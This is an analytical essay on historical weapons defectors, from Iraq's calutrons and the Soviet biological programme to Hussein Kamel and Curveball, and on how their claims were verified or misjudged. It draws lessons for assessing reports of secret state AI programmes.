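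Western governments already suspected a secret enrichment programme, but they expected a different technology. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that one of the inspectors' first aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that American analysts had discounted calutrons because the United States had found them slow and inefficient in the 1940s. Gsponer and Hurni (1995), in *Iraq's calutrons*, discuss an earlier clue, the discovery in 1979 at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, that Iraq was interested in calutrons. An official also told Albright and Hibbs that particles taken from Western hostages, whom Iraq had held near nuclear sites and freed in December 1990, pointed to calutrons. Officials did not consider the particles conclusive.

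In May, the inspectors had found that the largest building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had a power supply of more than 100 megawatts, though Iraq said that the plant made transformers. They could tell that the site wasn't a centrifuge plant or a missile factory, and the defector's account made it much easier to work out what it was. Veterans of the American calutron programme then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

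Reconnaissance images from the same weeks showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near the country's main nuclear research centre. On 23 June inspectors tried to enter a military site where they believed the equipment was. The Iraqis kept them out for three days, then let them into an empty compound. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at a camp in Fallujah. Guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred lorries leaving through the back. Their colleagues drove round the camp and photographed the load, and Iraqi security men fired at them. The discs were calutron magnets. A complete one was about 5.5 metres across and weighed over 50 tons. Thorne writes that even modern explosives had failed to destroy them.

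Iraq declared the enrichment programme on 7 July, according to the chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Confirmation came about seven weeks after the defection.

Press reports said the defector had revealed that Iraq had already made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but this figure was far too high. In July the inspectors' best estimate was 3 kilograms at most, and Davis and Kay later reported that Tarmiya's declared output was about 600 grams, enriched to an average of only 4 per cent. An official told Albright and Hibbs that the defector had "no first-hand knowledge" of the amount, and compared him to a car worker who installs one component and says that the car can do 150 miles an hour. It is unclear whether the defector gave the figure himself or someone added it when leaking his story.

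A Pentagon official told the New York Times that a more recent defector's tip had led inspectors that autumn to the Baghdad building, and the exact room, that held nuclear documents. Davis and Kay write that the papers recovered in Baghdad that week included design calculations for a bomb. But when inspectors made a detailed search of a named site for a reported underground reactor, they found no such facility, according to the United Nations account of the tenth nuclear inspection.

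The analysts judged calutrons improbable because a government that cared about cost would not have chosen them, but Iraq had cheap electricity and was willing to spend billions. This may be the most useful lesson for AI, because a state could likewise train models on older chips, or by a method that commercial laboratories have abandoned as wasteful. An intelligence service that dismissed an engineer's account because nobody else used the method would be repeating the analysts' mistake.

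### Pasechnik and Alibek on Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet case took far longer because foreign inspectors had no right to enter the sites. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Soviet research institute, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that Pasechnik described a vast weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. Its scientists were genetically engineering new pathogens, even though the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons.

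Western governments had suspected a violation since 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. Pasechnik's new information was mainly about scale. The Spectator (1993) reported, in an article that drew on him as a source, that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees in the 1980s. His hosts treated his account with caution at first because the West knew little about him, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

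In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow formally protested. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, answered in August, "We have no biological weapons." After long negotiations, British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991. According to the news article *Planning a Plague*, they saw aerosol chambers while their hosts continued the cover-up. Hoffman writes that the visitors left with deeper suspicions, but they had no equivalent of the photographs from Fallujah, because researchers can use an aerosol chamber to test a vaccine as well as a weapon.

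A change of government settled the central claim. In 1992, about two and a half years after Pasechnik defected, Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the offensive programme and said publicly that it had violated the convention (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have gone back to calling the programme purely defensive, and the military's records remain secret.

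Internal Soviet papers that Hoffman obtained make the later denials hard to believe. In January 1990, when the Foreign Ministry proposed sharing some information with the Americans, the defence minister objected that this would contradict all the Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. These papers are better evidence than a public statement because officials did not expect foreigners to read them. Even so, a senior official's letter to Mikhail Gorbachev, then the Soviet leader, about the programme was so selective that Hoffman counts it among the lies Soviet officials told one another. A foreign intelligence service that intercepted it would have learned that there was something to hide, but not the full truth.

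Ken Alibek, who had held a senior post at Biopreparat, reached the United States in autumn 1992, after Yeltsin's admission. The Guardian credits him with confirming Pasechnik's evidence. Both men had worked inside the organisation, so their agreement was good evidence about its laboratories, but weaker evidence about anything they might both have heard from colleagues. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions on biological warfare.

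The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007) examined Alibek's later claims. Philip Russell, a retired general and physician who worked on smallpox defence for the US government, told the newspaper that Alibek had solid first-hand knowledge of anthrax production. On other subjects, Russell said, Alibek would say something had happened, but it would turn out that he had "heard it from somebody".

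| Claim | Basis | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union ran a large offensive programme behind a civilian front | Both men held senior posts in it | Yeltsin's statement and Soviet papers support it |
| The programme produced anthrax for weapons | Alibek's own work | Russell found Alibek convincing on this |
| Soviet scientists put Ebola genes into smallpox | Russian scientific articles, according to Alibek | Russell thought it "probably not true" |
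| Iraq may have obtained smallpox | Partly Alibek's belief that any country with anthrax had smallpox too | Searches after 2003 found no biological weapons |
| Much of the programme survived Yeltsin's ban | Alibek's belief after he had left | Russia denies it; Zilinskas thinks parts continue |

Alibek's claims are weaker on subjects further from his own work, but his reputation lent him credibility even on subjects he had no access to. In March 2003 he said there was "no doubt in my mind" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. By then he also stood to gain financially from fear of biological attack. By his own count, he had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or his employers by 2007. He stood by his statements about Iraq and said he had spoken to people who had visited its sites.

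The same could happen with an AI engineer. Once inspectors or documents had confirmed the engineer's account of one institute's chips, officials might start asking what a different country was building. The engineer would have no more access to that information than other experts, but might still have a high reliability grade.

Pasechnik's case is more like a secret AI programme than the Iraqi case is, since much of the equipment had civilian uses and the organisation had a plausible civilian purpose. It is a discouraging precedent because, although two governments believed him enough to confront Moscow and their experts visited the laboratories, they still needed a new president's admission to confirm his account.

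### Hussein Kamel's two messages

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries before he defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995. Two weeks later Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, questioned him for about three hours alongside a colleague and an IAEA official. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the interview.

By then, Kamel's defection had probably achieved more than his answers would. Iraq's leaders no longer controlled what the inspectors might hear, and they began to release material they had withheld for years. A report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995) describes hundreds of thousands of pages on the nuclear programme. Iraq also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Inspectors had long suspected a biological weapons programme but lacked clear proof until that summer. Confirming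 this part of the story took only weeks because the Iraqi government supplied much of the evidence.

The interview was less useful as an independent test because the questioners often supplied the answer. Kamel said there had been very few biological missile warheads, Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed, which added little to what Ekeus already believed. The IAEA official tested him better by showing him a document supposedly addressed to him without first revealing what the inspectors thought of it. Kamel called it false, and the official replied that the inspectors had reached the same conclusion.

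Kamel also told them that "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed", and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons. But he said Iraq had kept blueprints and computer disks, and had hidden two missile launchers as a first step towards resuming production.

President George W. Bush cited what Kamel's defection had exposed in a televised speech on 7 October 2002, and Secretary of State Colin Powell did the same at the UN on 5 February 2003, as Democracy Now! recounts. Neither mentioned that Kamel had also said the weapons were gone. Newsweek then obtained the record of the interview in which he said this, and reported it.

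There were reasons to doubt him. He first said the biological weapons were destroyed after inspections began, then said they were destroyed before. He denied that Iraq had run a crash project in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although Iraq itself had described the project to inspectors. One of his questioners pointed out that UNSCOM could find no traces of the destruction of the biological weapons. He also spoke in 1995, so his account could not show what Iraq had done by 2003.

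On the other hand, Kamel had been in charge of the weapons programmes, and a general who wanted foreign help against Saddam had more to gain by saying that the weapons still existed. As an invented example, suppose an analyst thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Iraq still had them, and judged that Kamel would say they were gone 60 per cent of the time if they were gone and 20 per cent of the time if they were not. After his statement, the odds that Iraq still had weapons would fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or 57 per cent, so the analyst could reasonably have remained suspicious, but less than before.

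American investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes a CIA review of January 2006, which concluded that Iraq's statements had become mostly accurate by late 1995. The review covered the Iraqi government's statements, but Kamel had agreed with the government that the weapons were gone. Confirming this took a war and about a decade, whereas the existence of the old programmes had been confirmed in weeks.

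A claim that an AI programme has ended would be even harder to check. Inspectors can sometimes find the remains of a missile, but a deleted model leaves none, and nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. Even so, if an intelligence service believes an engineer about a hidden training site, it should also reconsider its estimate when the same engineer says that the ministry closed the site last spring.

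### Which conditions an AI claim would meet

The weapons claims became checkable for several reasons, and the next table compares them with a claim about a secret AI programme.

| What helped | In the weapons cases | For an AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Named places | Tarmiya; Biopreparat's institutes | Available for a large data centre, but perhaps not for a small research team |
| Telling objects | Calutron magnets | Rare, because ordinary data centres use the same chips |
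| A cover story that didn't fit | Far too much power for a transformer factory | A commercial data centre would need just as much power |
| Access | A Security Council resolution in Iraq; negotiated visits in the Soviet Union | No existing right of entry, so governments would have to negotiate |
| Written records | Bomb calculations in Baghdad; internal Soviet memos | Training logs, code and budgets, if nobody has deleted or altered them |
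| Visible attempts to hide things | Lorries full of magnets | Visible if the state moves chips, but not if it copies a model over a network |

The engineer's claim about a 100-megawatt site in a named valley meets the first condition as well as Tarmiya did. But the ministry could say that it runs a data centre there, and an inspector in the main hall would see a data centre.

Access would therefore be most useful if it included records and staff. Inspectors would need to see which jobs had run on the chips, compare the logs with electricity use and question operators separately. The Security Council could impose such terms on Iraq because Iraq had just lost a war. A powerful state with an AI programme would probably offer visits more like the Soviet ones, with time to prepare for them. In Iraq, every attempt that gave at least six hours' notice failed, according to Davis and Kay, and the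 first without notice produced the photographs.

These cases are famous because somebody confirmed them, so they don't show how often defectors tell the truth. If 200 defectors described secret programmes, 20 were right, and inspectors confirmed five of those, a history of the five would contain only truthful defectors, even though 180 of the 200 were wrong. The history would look the same if 150 had been right and inspectors had still confirmed only five.

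Selection also affects what the confirmed cases have in common. Accounts that name places and describe large objects are easier to confirm, so they are more likely to enter the record, whether or not the defectors who gave them are more honest than others. An engineer who truthfully described twelve researchers and a single server might never appear in it.

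## Curveball and Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories

When American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons, they relied mainly on one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, whom they could not question. He said he had helped to build germ factories on lorries. Colin Powell repeated the story in his UN speech of 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion, but the lorries did not exist. The fullest public account of the mistake is in the *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a panel that President George W. Bush set up to review American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

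### From a refugee centre to Washington

Curveball flew to Munich on a tourist visa in November 1999 and asked for asylum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, which draws on about 30 interviews. He first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison in Iraq. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped lorries to brew germs. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, assigned him two case officers and a team of chemists, biologists and other experts, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001.

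Curveball said he had joined an engineering centre in Baghdad after university, had started working on the lorries in 1995, and had helped assemble one unit in 1997 at Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses south-east of the city. He gave dimensions and temperatures for the equipment, named more than a dozen colleagues and helped the Germans build a scale model of the site. He also named other sites, but said he knew about those only second-hand.

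The BND shared summaries with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) but would not let Americans meet Curveball, saying that he hated Americans. He spoke Arabic through an interpreter, some English and, increasingly, German. The BND wrote its summaries in German, and a DIA team in Munich translated them into English and summarised them again. The DIA sent 95 reports to other agencies, where the main readers were analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis. CIA artists then drew the lorries from Curveball's rough sketches.

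Nobody on the American side checked who Curveball was, which the Commission called a serious failure. The DIA's human-intelligence branch told the Commission that it was only a "conduit", and that analysts validated the source if they found his information credible. Analysts can judge whether an account is consistent, technically plausible and within reach of someone in the claimed job. They can't tell from the text whether the source held that job, what he wants or whether a hostile service controls him, so the DIA's rule would validate a liar with a credible story. The DIA's lack of access to Curveball did not excuse it, because the CIA's operations officers routinely assessed sources they could not meet.

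### Why analysts believed him

Richard Kerr, a former CIA deputy director who led an internal review, defended the analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Defector's Tales Bolstered U.S. Case for War*. He said that when an agency can't question a source, it asks whether the account makes sense and whether the source could have been in the right place to know. Curveball passed both checks. They are sensible first checks, but a well-informed liar can pass them too.

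His account also fitted a theory that predated his defection. In 1992 UN inspectors who could not find Iraq's germ factories speculated that they might be on lorries. In 1995 an Iraqi general told inspectors that he had proposed mobile production in 1988, but that officials had rejected it as impractical. Inspectors also found military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". Curveball said Iraq had moved the work onto lorries in 1995, the year it admitted to its old programme, and analysts found this logical. They believed his reports partly because they fitted the theory, then took the reports as evidence that the theory was almost certainly true, so they were partly counting the same suspicion twice.

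The technical detail also impressed them. American contractors reproduced his design and found that it worked. But a trained chemical engineer can design a workable fermenter that nobody has built. Zilinskas, the historian of the Soviet programme, had inspected 61 biological facilities in Iraq in 1994 and thought mobile laboratories would be difficult to build, dangerous to operate and hard to hide. A workable design would be even weaker evidence of a secret AI programme, because working methods for AI are already public.

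Curveball was precise about pumps and tanks but could not say which microbes the lorries were meant to produce. This gap in his knowledge also made him more believable. A BND analyst told the Los Angeles Times that it would have been easier to assume he was lying if he had claimed expertise in biological weapons. If precision and vagueness both make a source more believable, neither is strong evidence that his claims are true.

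Satellite images confirmed that some of the buildings Curveball described were real. A CIA analyst told Senate investigators that this counted as corroboration even though the images showed no sign of germ production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*. The chief of the CIA operations group that covered Germany objected that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the place, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

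A warehouse looks the same from above whether the man describing it built weapons there or installed farm machinery, so an overhead image that matches his description barely supports the weapons claim (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Similarly, an engineer who correctly describes a data centre's gate and cooling units has given little evidence that it houses a secret AI programme.

Lastly, other sources seemed to support Curveball's account. An asylum seeker had provided one report of a transportable germ facility, and another man had provided one of fermenters on lorries and railway wagons. A third source, linked to an Iraqi exile group, was already a known fabricator. David Kay, who led the CIA's search for weapons after the invasion, said that the first two had only heard of a mobile programme and never claimed to have seen it. The asylum seeker withdrew his statement in October 2003.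 The CIA also discovered that the other man was not the direct source of the information it had attributed to him. Even before those discoveries, only two other reports supported Curveball's almost 100, and both may have repeated the same rumour.

### The warnings

The first warning came in May 2000, when the BND let an American doctor working with the CIA take a sample of Curveball's blood. Curveball had reportedly described a 1998 accident that killed 12 germ-warfare technicians, and the doctor wanted to know whether it had exposed him to anything. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had told the Americans that he spoke none.

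In early 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting because of its technical detail. However, it was not convinced he was wholly reliable, and it thought some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

None of this proved that he was lying. People who drink too much and miss appointments can have real secrets, and the Commission accepted that the early signs pointed more to instability than to dishonesty. The change in his reporting over time was more worrying. According to the group chief, his reporting improved significantly and then declined once he had the German equivalent of a green card. The decline alone is weak evidence, because a genuine source might lose interest after getting what he wanted. The improvement is harder to explain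 innocently, though better questions from the BND's experts could account for some of it. Settling his asylum before the detailed questioning would have ruled out a bid for residency as the reason for the improvement.

The most serious warning came over lunch in Washington in September or early October 2002. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) says that Tyler Drumheller, head of the CIA's European division, wanted the BND's representative to arrange a meeting with Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the representative told him not to bother, because Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be "a fabricator". He added that the BND would deny all this if asked officially, to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller says he passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the case against Iraq had plenty of other support.

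### The meeting of 19 December 2002

By December the US government wanted to use Curveball's story in public. On 19 December the executive assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to decide how far to trust it. Those present included the WINPAC analyst who covered Iraq's biological weapons and the group chief, whom Prados names as Margaret Henoch.

Henoch had taken a milder view in an email before the meeting, writing that Curveball had "some access to some of this information" and had perhaps been embellishing "a bit" while he needed help with resettlement. She told the Commission that at the meeting she argued the CIA should not rely on him at all, because nobody had vetted him, the Germans had doubts, and he could have taken some of his material from public sources. The analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and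 supported by another source, and questioned whether Henoch knew the reports well enough to judge them.

Both women remembered a heated argument. The Los Angeles Times describes a meeting, possibly this one, at which the analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet. "Exactly, it's on the Internet!" the group chief answered. "That's where he got it too."

The analyst prevailed with the executive assistant, who considered her the master of the case. His draft summary the next day stated that American agencies had judged Curveball credible after an "exhaustive review". It mentioned only later that the Germans might be downgrading their own assessment. When the analyst read this, she asked why the operations officers had not shared that information and whether she could see it. She already knew of several earlier warnings, but on this point she and the operations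 officers had been arguing from different information.

Henoch says she then took her concerns to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, who told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should do it. Pavitt did not recall the conversation but said he would have agreed that the decision belonged to the analysts. Leaving the decision to them repeated the DIA's mistake in a milder form. The analyst knew far more about germ weapons, but the questions that eventually exposed Curveball, when he had lost his job and where he had been in 1998, required no knowledge of biology. The temptation to leave everything to the technical experts would probably be stronger with an AI engineer, since so few case officers can follow the subject.

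The Germans refused access again on 20 December. They did allow Washington to use the information publicly, provided that it protected the source.

### What the CIA's leaders heard before Powell's speech

Drumheller says he warned both McLaughlin and George Tenet, the CIA's director. Both deny it. McLaughlin wrote in a statement of 1 April 2005 that he would never have allowed Powell to use the material if anyone had made the doubts clear to him.

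| Occasion | Account of a warning | Response | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch, autumn 2002 | The German told Drumheller that Curveball might be a fabricator | Tenet's memoir: the German later said he had warned only of a single, unverifiable source | Henoch's December email mentions German doubts |
| Meeting, 19 December | Henoch argued against relying on Curveball | McLaughlin did not recall hearing about the meeting | Emails and the draft summary survive |
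| Late January 2003 | Drumheller warned McLaughlin, who said, "Oh my! I hope that's not true" | McLaughlin has no memory of this | Henoch and Pavitt remember Drumheller telling them about it |
| Telephone call, 4 February | Drumheller told Tenet that the German reporting had problems | Tenet says he only asked for a phone number | Both agree that they spoke |

The written record supports Drumheller in part. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany reported that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using it. On 3 February, two days before the speech, Drumheller's division told McLaughlin's assistant by email that the BND could not vouch for the information and feared that Curveball had lacked direct access. Neither message called him a fabricator. The Commission concluded that the criticism became less pointed when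 it was put in writing and as it moved up the CIA. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed any of the doubts to Powell.

In a good counter-argument, McLaughlin wrote that if a German official really said "fabricator" in the autumn of 2002, the CIA should have recorded it at once in a formal notice and withdrawn some or all of the reports. Nobody did, and nobody objected during months of briefings that used the material. Part of the explanation is that Drumheller and Pavitt knew about the problems with Curveball but say they didn't know how much depended on him. WINPAC's analysts knew about the problems and how much depended on him, but they believed him.

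The doctor who had taken the blood sample also tried to raise the alarm on 4 February, after reading a draft of the speech. His supervisor at the CIA wrote back that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". The supervisor added that "in the interest of truth" they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning, but the Los Angeles Times found no evidence that anyone gave that warning.

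### How failed searches became evidence of concealment

UN inspectors had been looking for mobile germ-weapons laboratories for years before Curveball described them. In 1994, after a tip from Israeli intelligence, they stopped ice-cream lorries in Baghdad, but the lorries were carrying ice cream. In 1996 Dutch intelligence sent a list of the laboratories' supposed number plates, but the inspectors never found any of those plates. In March 1997 a spy plane photographed suspicious lorries outside a garage that Iraqi intelligence used. Inspectors rushed there and found building materials.

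In September 2001 the CIA told the US Secretary of Defense that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate" the mobile laboratories "are well hidden". But, as with the engineer's site, a failed search can't count as evidence for the claim. The Commission noted that the analysts apparently never considered that the lorries might not exist.

In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of Djerf al Nadaf showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the lorries took. Analysts likewise set this aside, suggesting that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. They were thus treating evidence against Curveball as a sign of Iraqi deception, although their idea had some support, because other information indicated that the Iraqis had broken and rebuilt part of the wall.

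The analysts had reasons to expect deception. They had badly underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 war, and Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years. The Commission thought it was reasonable to start by assuming that he still had weapons. The analysts went wrong by holding to that assumption whatever the evidence, in effect demanding proof that the weapons were gone. In 12 years the intelligence agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed them. Officers tended to dismiss sources' claims that he had as disinformation. The belief in germ lorries also affected judgements about chemical weapons. One senior analyst had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity until Curveball's reports pushed him back.

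A UN team inspected the wall when it searched Djerf al Nadaf on 8 or 9 February 2003, days after Powell's speech. Rocco Casagrande, a microbiologist, took samples inside the warehouse, and they showed no trace of germ agents. That was modest evidence, because the supposed accident had happened five years earlier and someone could have cleaned the building. The wall was stronger evidence against Curveball's account. It was permanent and six feet high, and the warehouse had no doors where he had said the lorries went in and out. The inspectors had disproved the temporary-wall explanation more than five weeks before the invasion, but American officials did not withdraw the claim.

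A failed search would be even easier to explain away with AI, because a state really can spread training over several sites or delete a model. When analysts write down what they expect to find before a search, they should include the findings that would make them abandon the engineer's claim.

### The German reply

Five senior BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that Washington had exaggerated what Curveball said. They said that he never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so, and that much of his information was vague and second-hand. President Bush said that "first-hand witnesses" had described at least seven mobile factories, but Curveball had claimed to have visited only one site. Powell told the Security Council about an eyewitness to the 1998 accident, but the BND supervisor said that Curveball had only heard rumours of it.

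American analysts expressed more confidence in their estimates after 2001, although they had no new information from Curveball. They had calculated how much seven mobile laboratories could produce if they ran continuously for six months, and this helped make the threat sound much larger.

But the BND also had a reputation to protect. It had refused to let the Americans question Curveball, and had approved the public use of his claims less than seven weeks before the speech. When the Commission reported in 2005, the BND still officially stood by him. It would also have been odd for the Germans to allow the blood test in 2000 if Curveball had told them only that he had heard rumours of an accident, though they may have been humouring an American misunderstanding.

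The original transcripts might settle what Curveball said. The CIA asked for them on 24 January 2003, and Prados writes that the BND refused. The DIA officer who had handled the reports told the Senate that Curveball had never claimed that his project produced biological agents, then corrected himself and explained that he had misread some of the reports. If a partner service passes on an AI engineer's account, the transcript in the original language could matter almost as much as access to the engineer, because a translator could make a planned system sound finished by writing "has trained" instead of "will train".

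The two governments also reassured each other. McLaughlin took German permission to use the material as a sign that the BND trusted it. BND officials say their American colleagues repeatedly told them that three or four other sources had confirmed the story. When the BND supervisor watched Powell on television, he assumed the Americans "must have tons of stuff".

### What investigators found in Baghdad

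In spring 2003 American-led forces found two trailers full of equipment in Iraq, and the CIA announced that the trailers were probably mobile germ factories. Curveball looked at photographs of them and said that some components resembled those he had installed. The trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. When 15 analysts reviewed the evidence for the DIA, only one still thought the trailers were for germ warfare, and that analyst had helped to write the original announcement.

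A WINPAC analyst called "Jerry", who had championed Curveball, went to Iraq to investigate the defector's past. His team found a personnel file showing that Curveball had been a low-level trainee and had lost his job in 1995, when he claimed to have started work on the lorries. The supposed designers of the project had never heard of him. Relatives said he had been abroad at the time of the 1998 accident, and travel records later confirmed it.

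By the end of October 2003 the investigators had concluded that Curveball's reporting was "all false". Jerry's office director accused him of "making waves", and Jerry later had to leave WINPAC. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. When its officer showed him satellite images that contradicted his account, Curveball suggested that someone had doctored them, and he eventually stopped answering. The CIA and the DIA withdrew his reports in May.

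A payroll, a passport record or a former boss could expose an AI engineer's false claims just as well, but would be hard to reach. The CIA could read Curveball's file because an army had captured Baghdad. Nobody is likely to get access to the records of a powerful state's AI institute by invasion, so a fabricated report about it could go unexposed for decades. Travel is easier to check from outside, since the border records of friendly countries might show that the engineer was abroad during a training run they claim to have watched.

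### The admission of 2011

Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, was still denying everything to CNN in late 2007, according to Watching America's *I Lied to Free My Country* (2011). In February 2011 he admitted to The Guardian, in an interview reprinted by Common Dreams (2011), that he had made up the lorries. RFE/RL quotes him as saying, "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime."

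Janabi's explanation conflicts with the CIA's theory that he lied to get asylum. The International Business Times' *Janabi (Curveball) admits to lying about Iraqi biological weapons program* reports his claim that a German official first asked about his work three weeks after he received asylum in 2000. The Los Angeles Times dates the asylum to 2001, after more than a year of questioning. Janabi is a poor witness to his own motives, because he helped to start a war and may prefer to say he did it for his country rather than to get asylum. He could also have had both motives.

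According to DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel*, Curveball also said that the BND once confronted him with a denial from his former boss and he took back his story, but the BND went on treating him as a serious source. If so, the Germans had far better evidence against him than they gave the Americans, but this claim too rests on his word.

It is still unclear whether Curveball invented the lorries entirely. Records from the engineering centre show that in 1995 Iraqi officials considered mounting seed-handling machinery on lorries, but put it in warehouses like those at Djerf al Nadaf instead. He may have heard about that plan at work and based his story about mobile germ laboratories on it.

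## How source labels, repetition and failed withdrawals mislead decision-makers

When Colin Powell described Iraq's mobile germ laboratories to the UN in February 2003, he referred to four human sources, but nearly all the detail came from one, Curveball, who had supplied almost 100 reports. The other three had supplied one each. Nine months earlier, the DIA had warned other agencies that one of those three was a fabricator, but nobody told Powell.

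### The wording of the October 2002 estimate

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement, on Iraq's weapons. The Commission that reviewed the intelligence failure quotes several statements about Iraq's germ weapons from before the Estimate, and their wording became more certain over two years.

| Date | Who was writing or speaking | Wording |
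|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | US agencies, in a special report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | The CIA's weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three germ agents |
| July 2002 | The CIA, to senior officials | Iraq has mobile plants, "according to defectors" |
| September 2002 | George Tenet, to Senate committees | "we know" Iraq has developed mobile production |
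| October 2002 | US agencies, in the estimate | Iraq has mobile plants, according to "multiple sensitive sources" |

Curveball's reports had stopped in September 2001, and the other three sources had added only one report each. The phrase "multiple sensitive sources" was literally true, but a minister could not have known from it that one man had supplied about 97 per cent of the reports.

The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". Analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would take the word to mean that somebody had vetted him. The same label could easily mislead readers of a report on AI, because an expert who calls the engineer's account of a training run credible may mean only that the method would work.

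Other qualifications disappeared when analysts shortened the text. The estimate's summary gave even odds that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox, but omitted the main text's caution that "credible evidence is limited". Officials told investigators for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that they had left this out partly to save space. A State Department analyst agreed that somebody who read only the summary would "absolutely" have been misled. The estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length, so many readers probably stopped at the summary. The length may also have suggested that there was plenty of evidence behind it.

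### How one source came to look like several

Even analysts often couldn't tell how many sources they had. A raw CIA report normally didn't show whether it came from the same person as the previous one, so five reports could have come from five sources or from one source interviewed five times.

Daily briefings added more repetition. The Commission saw some of the articles on Iraq from the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the president and a few senior officials. Some had headlines more alarming than their text, and some credited several sources when the information depended mostly on one. The Commission also noticed that when an official asked a follow-up question, the answer usually went out as another article. If a president worried about AGI asks three questions about the engineer, other readers of the briefing may see four articles on a secret AI programme in a fortnight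 and could reasonably conclude that new evidence keeps arriving.

Intelligence sharing between countries can also make one source look like several. Western governments seemed to agree about Iraq partly because they had shared so many reports, and even finished analysis, without saying where the information came from. Britain had received Curveball's reports too, so British and American agreement on the mobile laboratories was much weaker evidence than two independent findings would have been.

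Inside the CIA, citing the number of sources became a way to end arguments. The American doctor who had met Curveball also questioned the other sources. According to an officer who spoke to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the CIA's lead analyst on Iraqi germ weapons answered that there were multiple sources and that the doctor had not seen all their reporting. That reply is hard to challenge because the doubter can't inspect the evidence. Yet one of those sources was the asylum seeker with a single report. When the doctor saw that report in Powell's draft, he asked "Why now?" and wrote that nobody had given it much credence when it first arrived.

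One reason analysts believed the story is that it matched what they expected. A State Department analyst told the senators that American specialists thought germ-weapons programmes everywhere were moving from large plants to small, mobile ones, which was "kind of like a built-in bias". Many people now expect governments to race for AGI in secret. A report of a hidden project would fit that expectation, and an analyst who has read ten speculative articles about such projects may take it as confirmation.

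### The notice that analysts missed

The fabricator among Powell's four sources was an Iraqi major. Representatives of the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, brought him to the DIA in February 2002. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. According to *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*, the Lawrence Journal-World's summary of the Senate's findings, a DIA officer who questioned him thought he had embellished his story and been coached. The DIA's first report left out these doubts.

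In *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress*, Orton (2019) describes what happened next, drawing on a later Senate investigation. The major passed a polygraph. In March, against the DIA's instructions, he took part in a media event organised by the INC, and the DIA broke off contact. A foreign service that had interviewed him in December 2001 had already found him unreliable. In May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice, a formal warning to recipients that it judged his reports to be invented.

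Senior policymakers learned that he was unreliable, according to the Commission. But analysts began using his report again in July, and it went into the October estimate and then Powell's speech.

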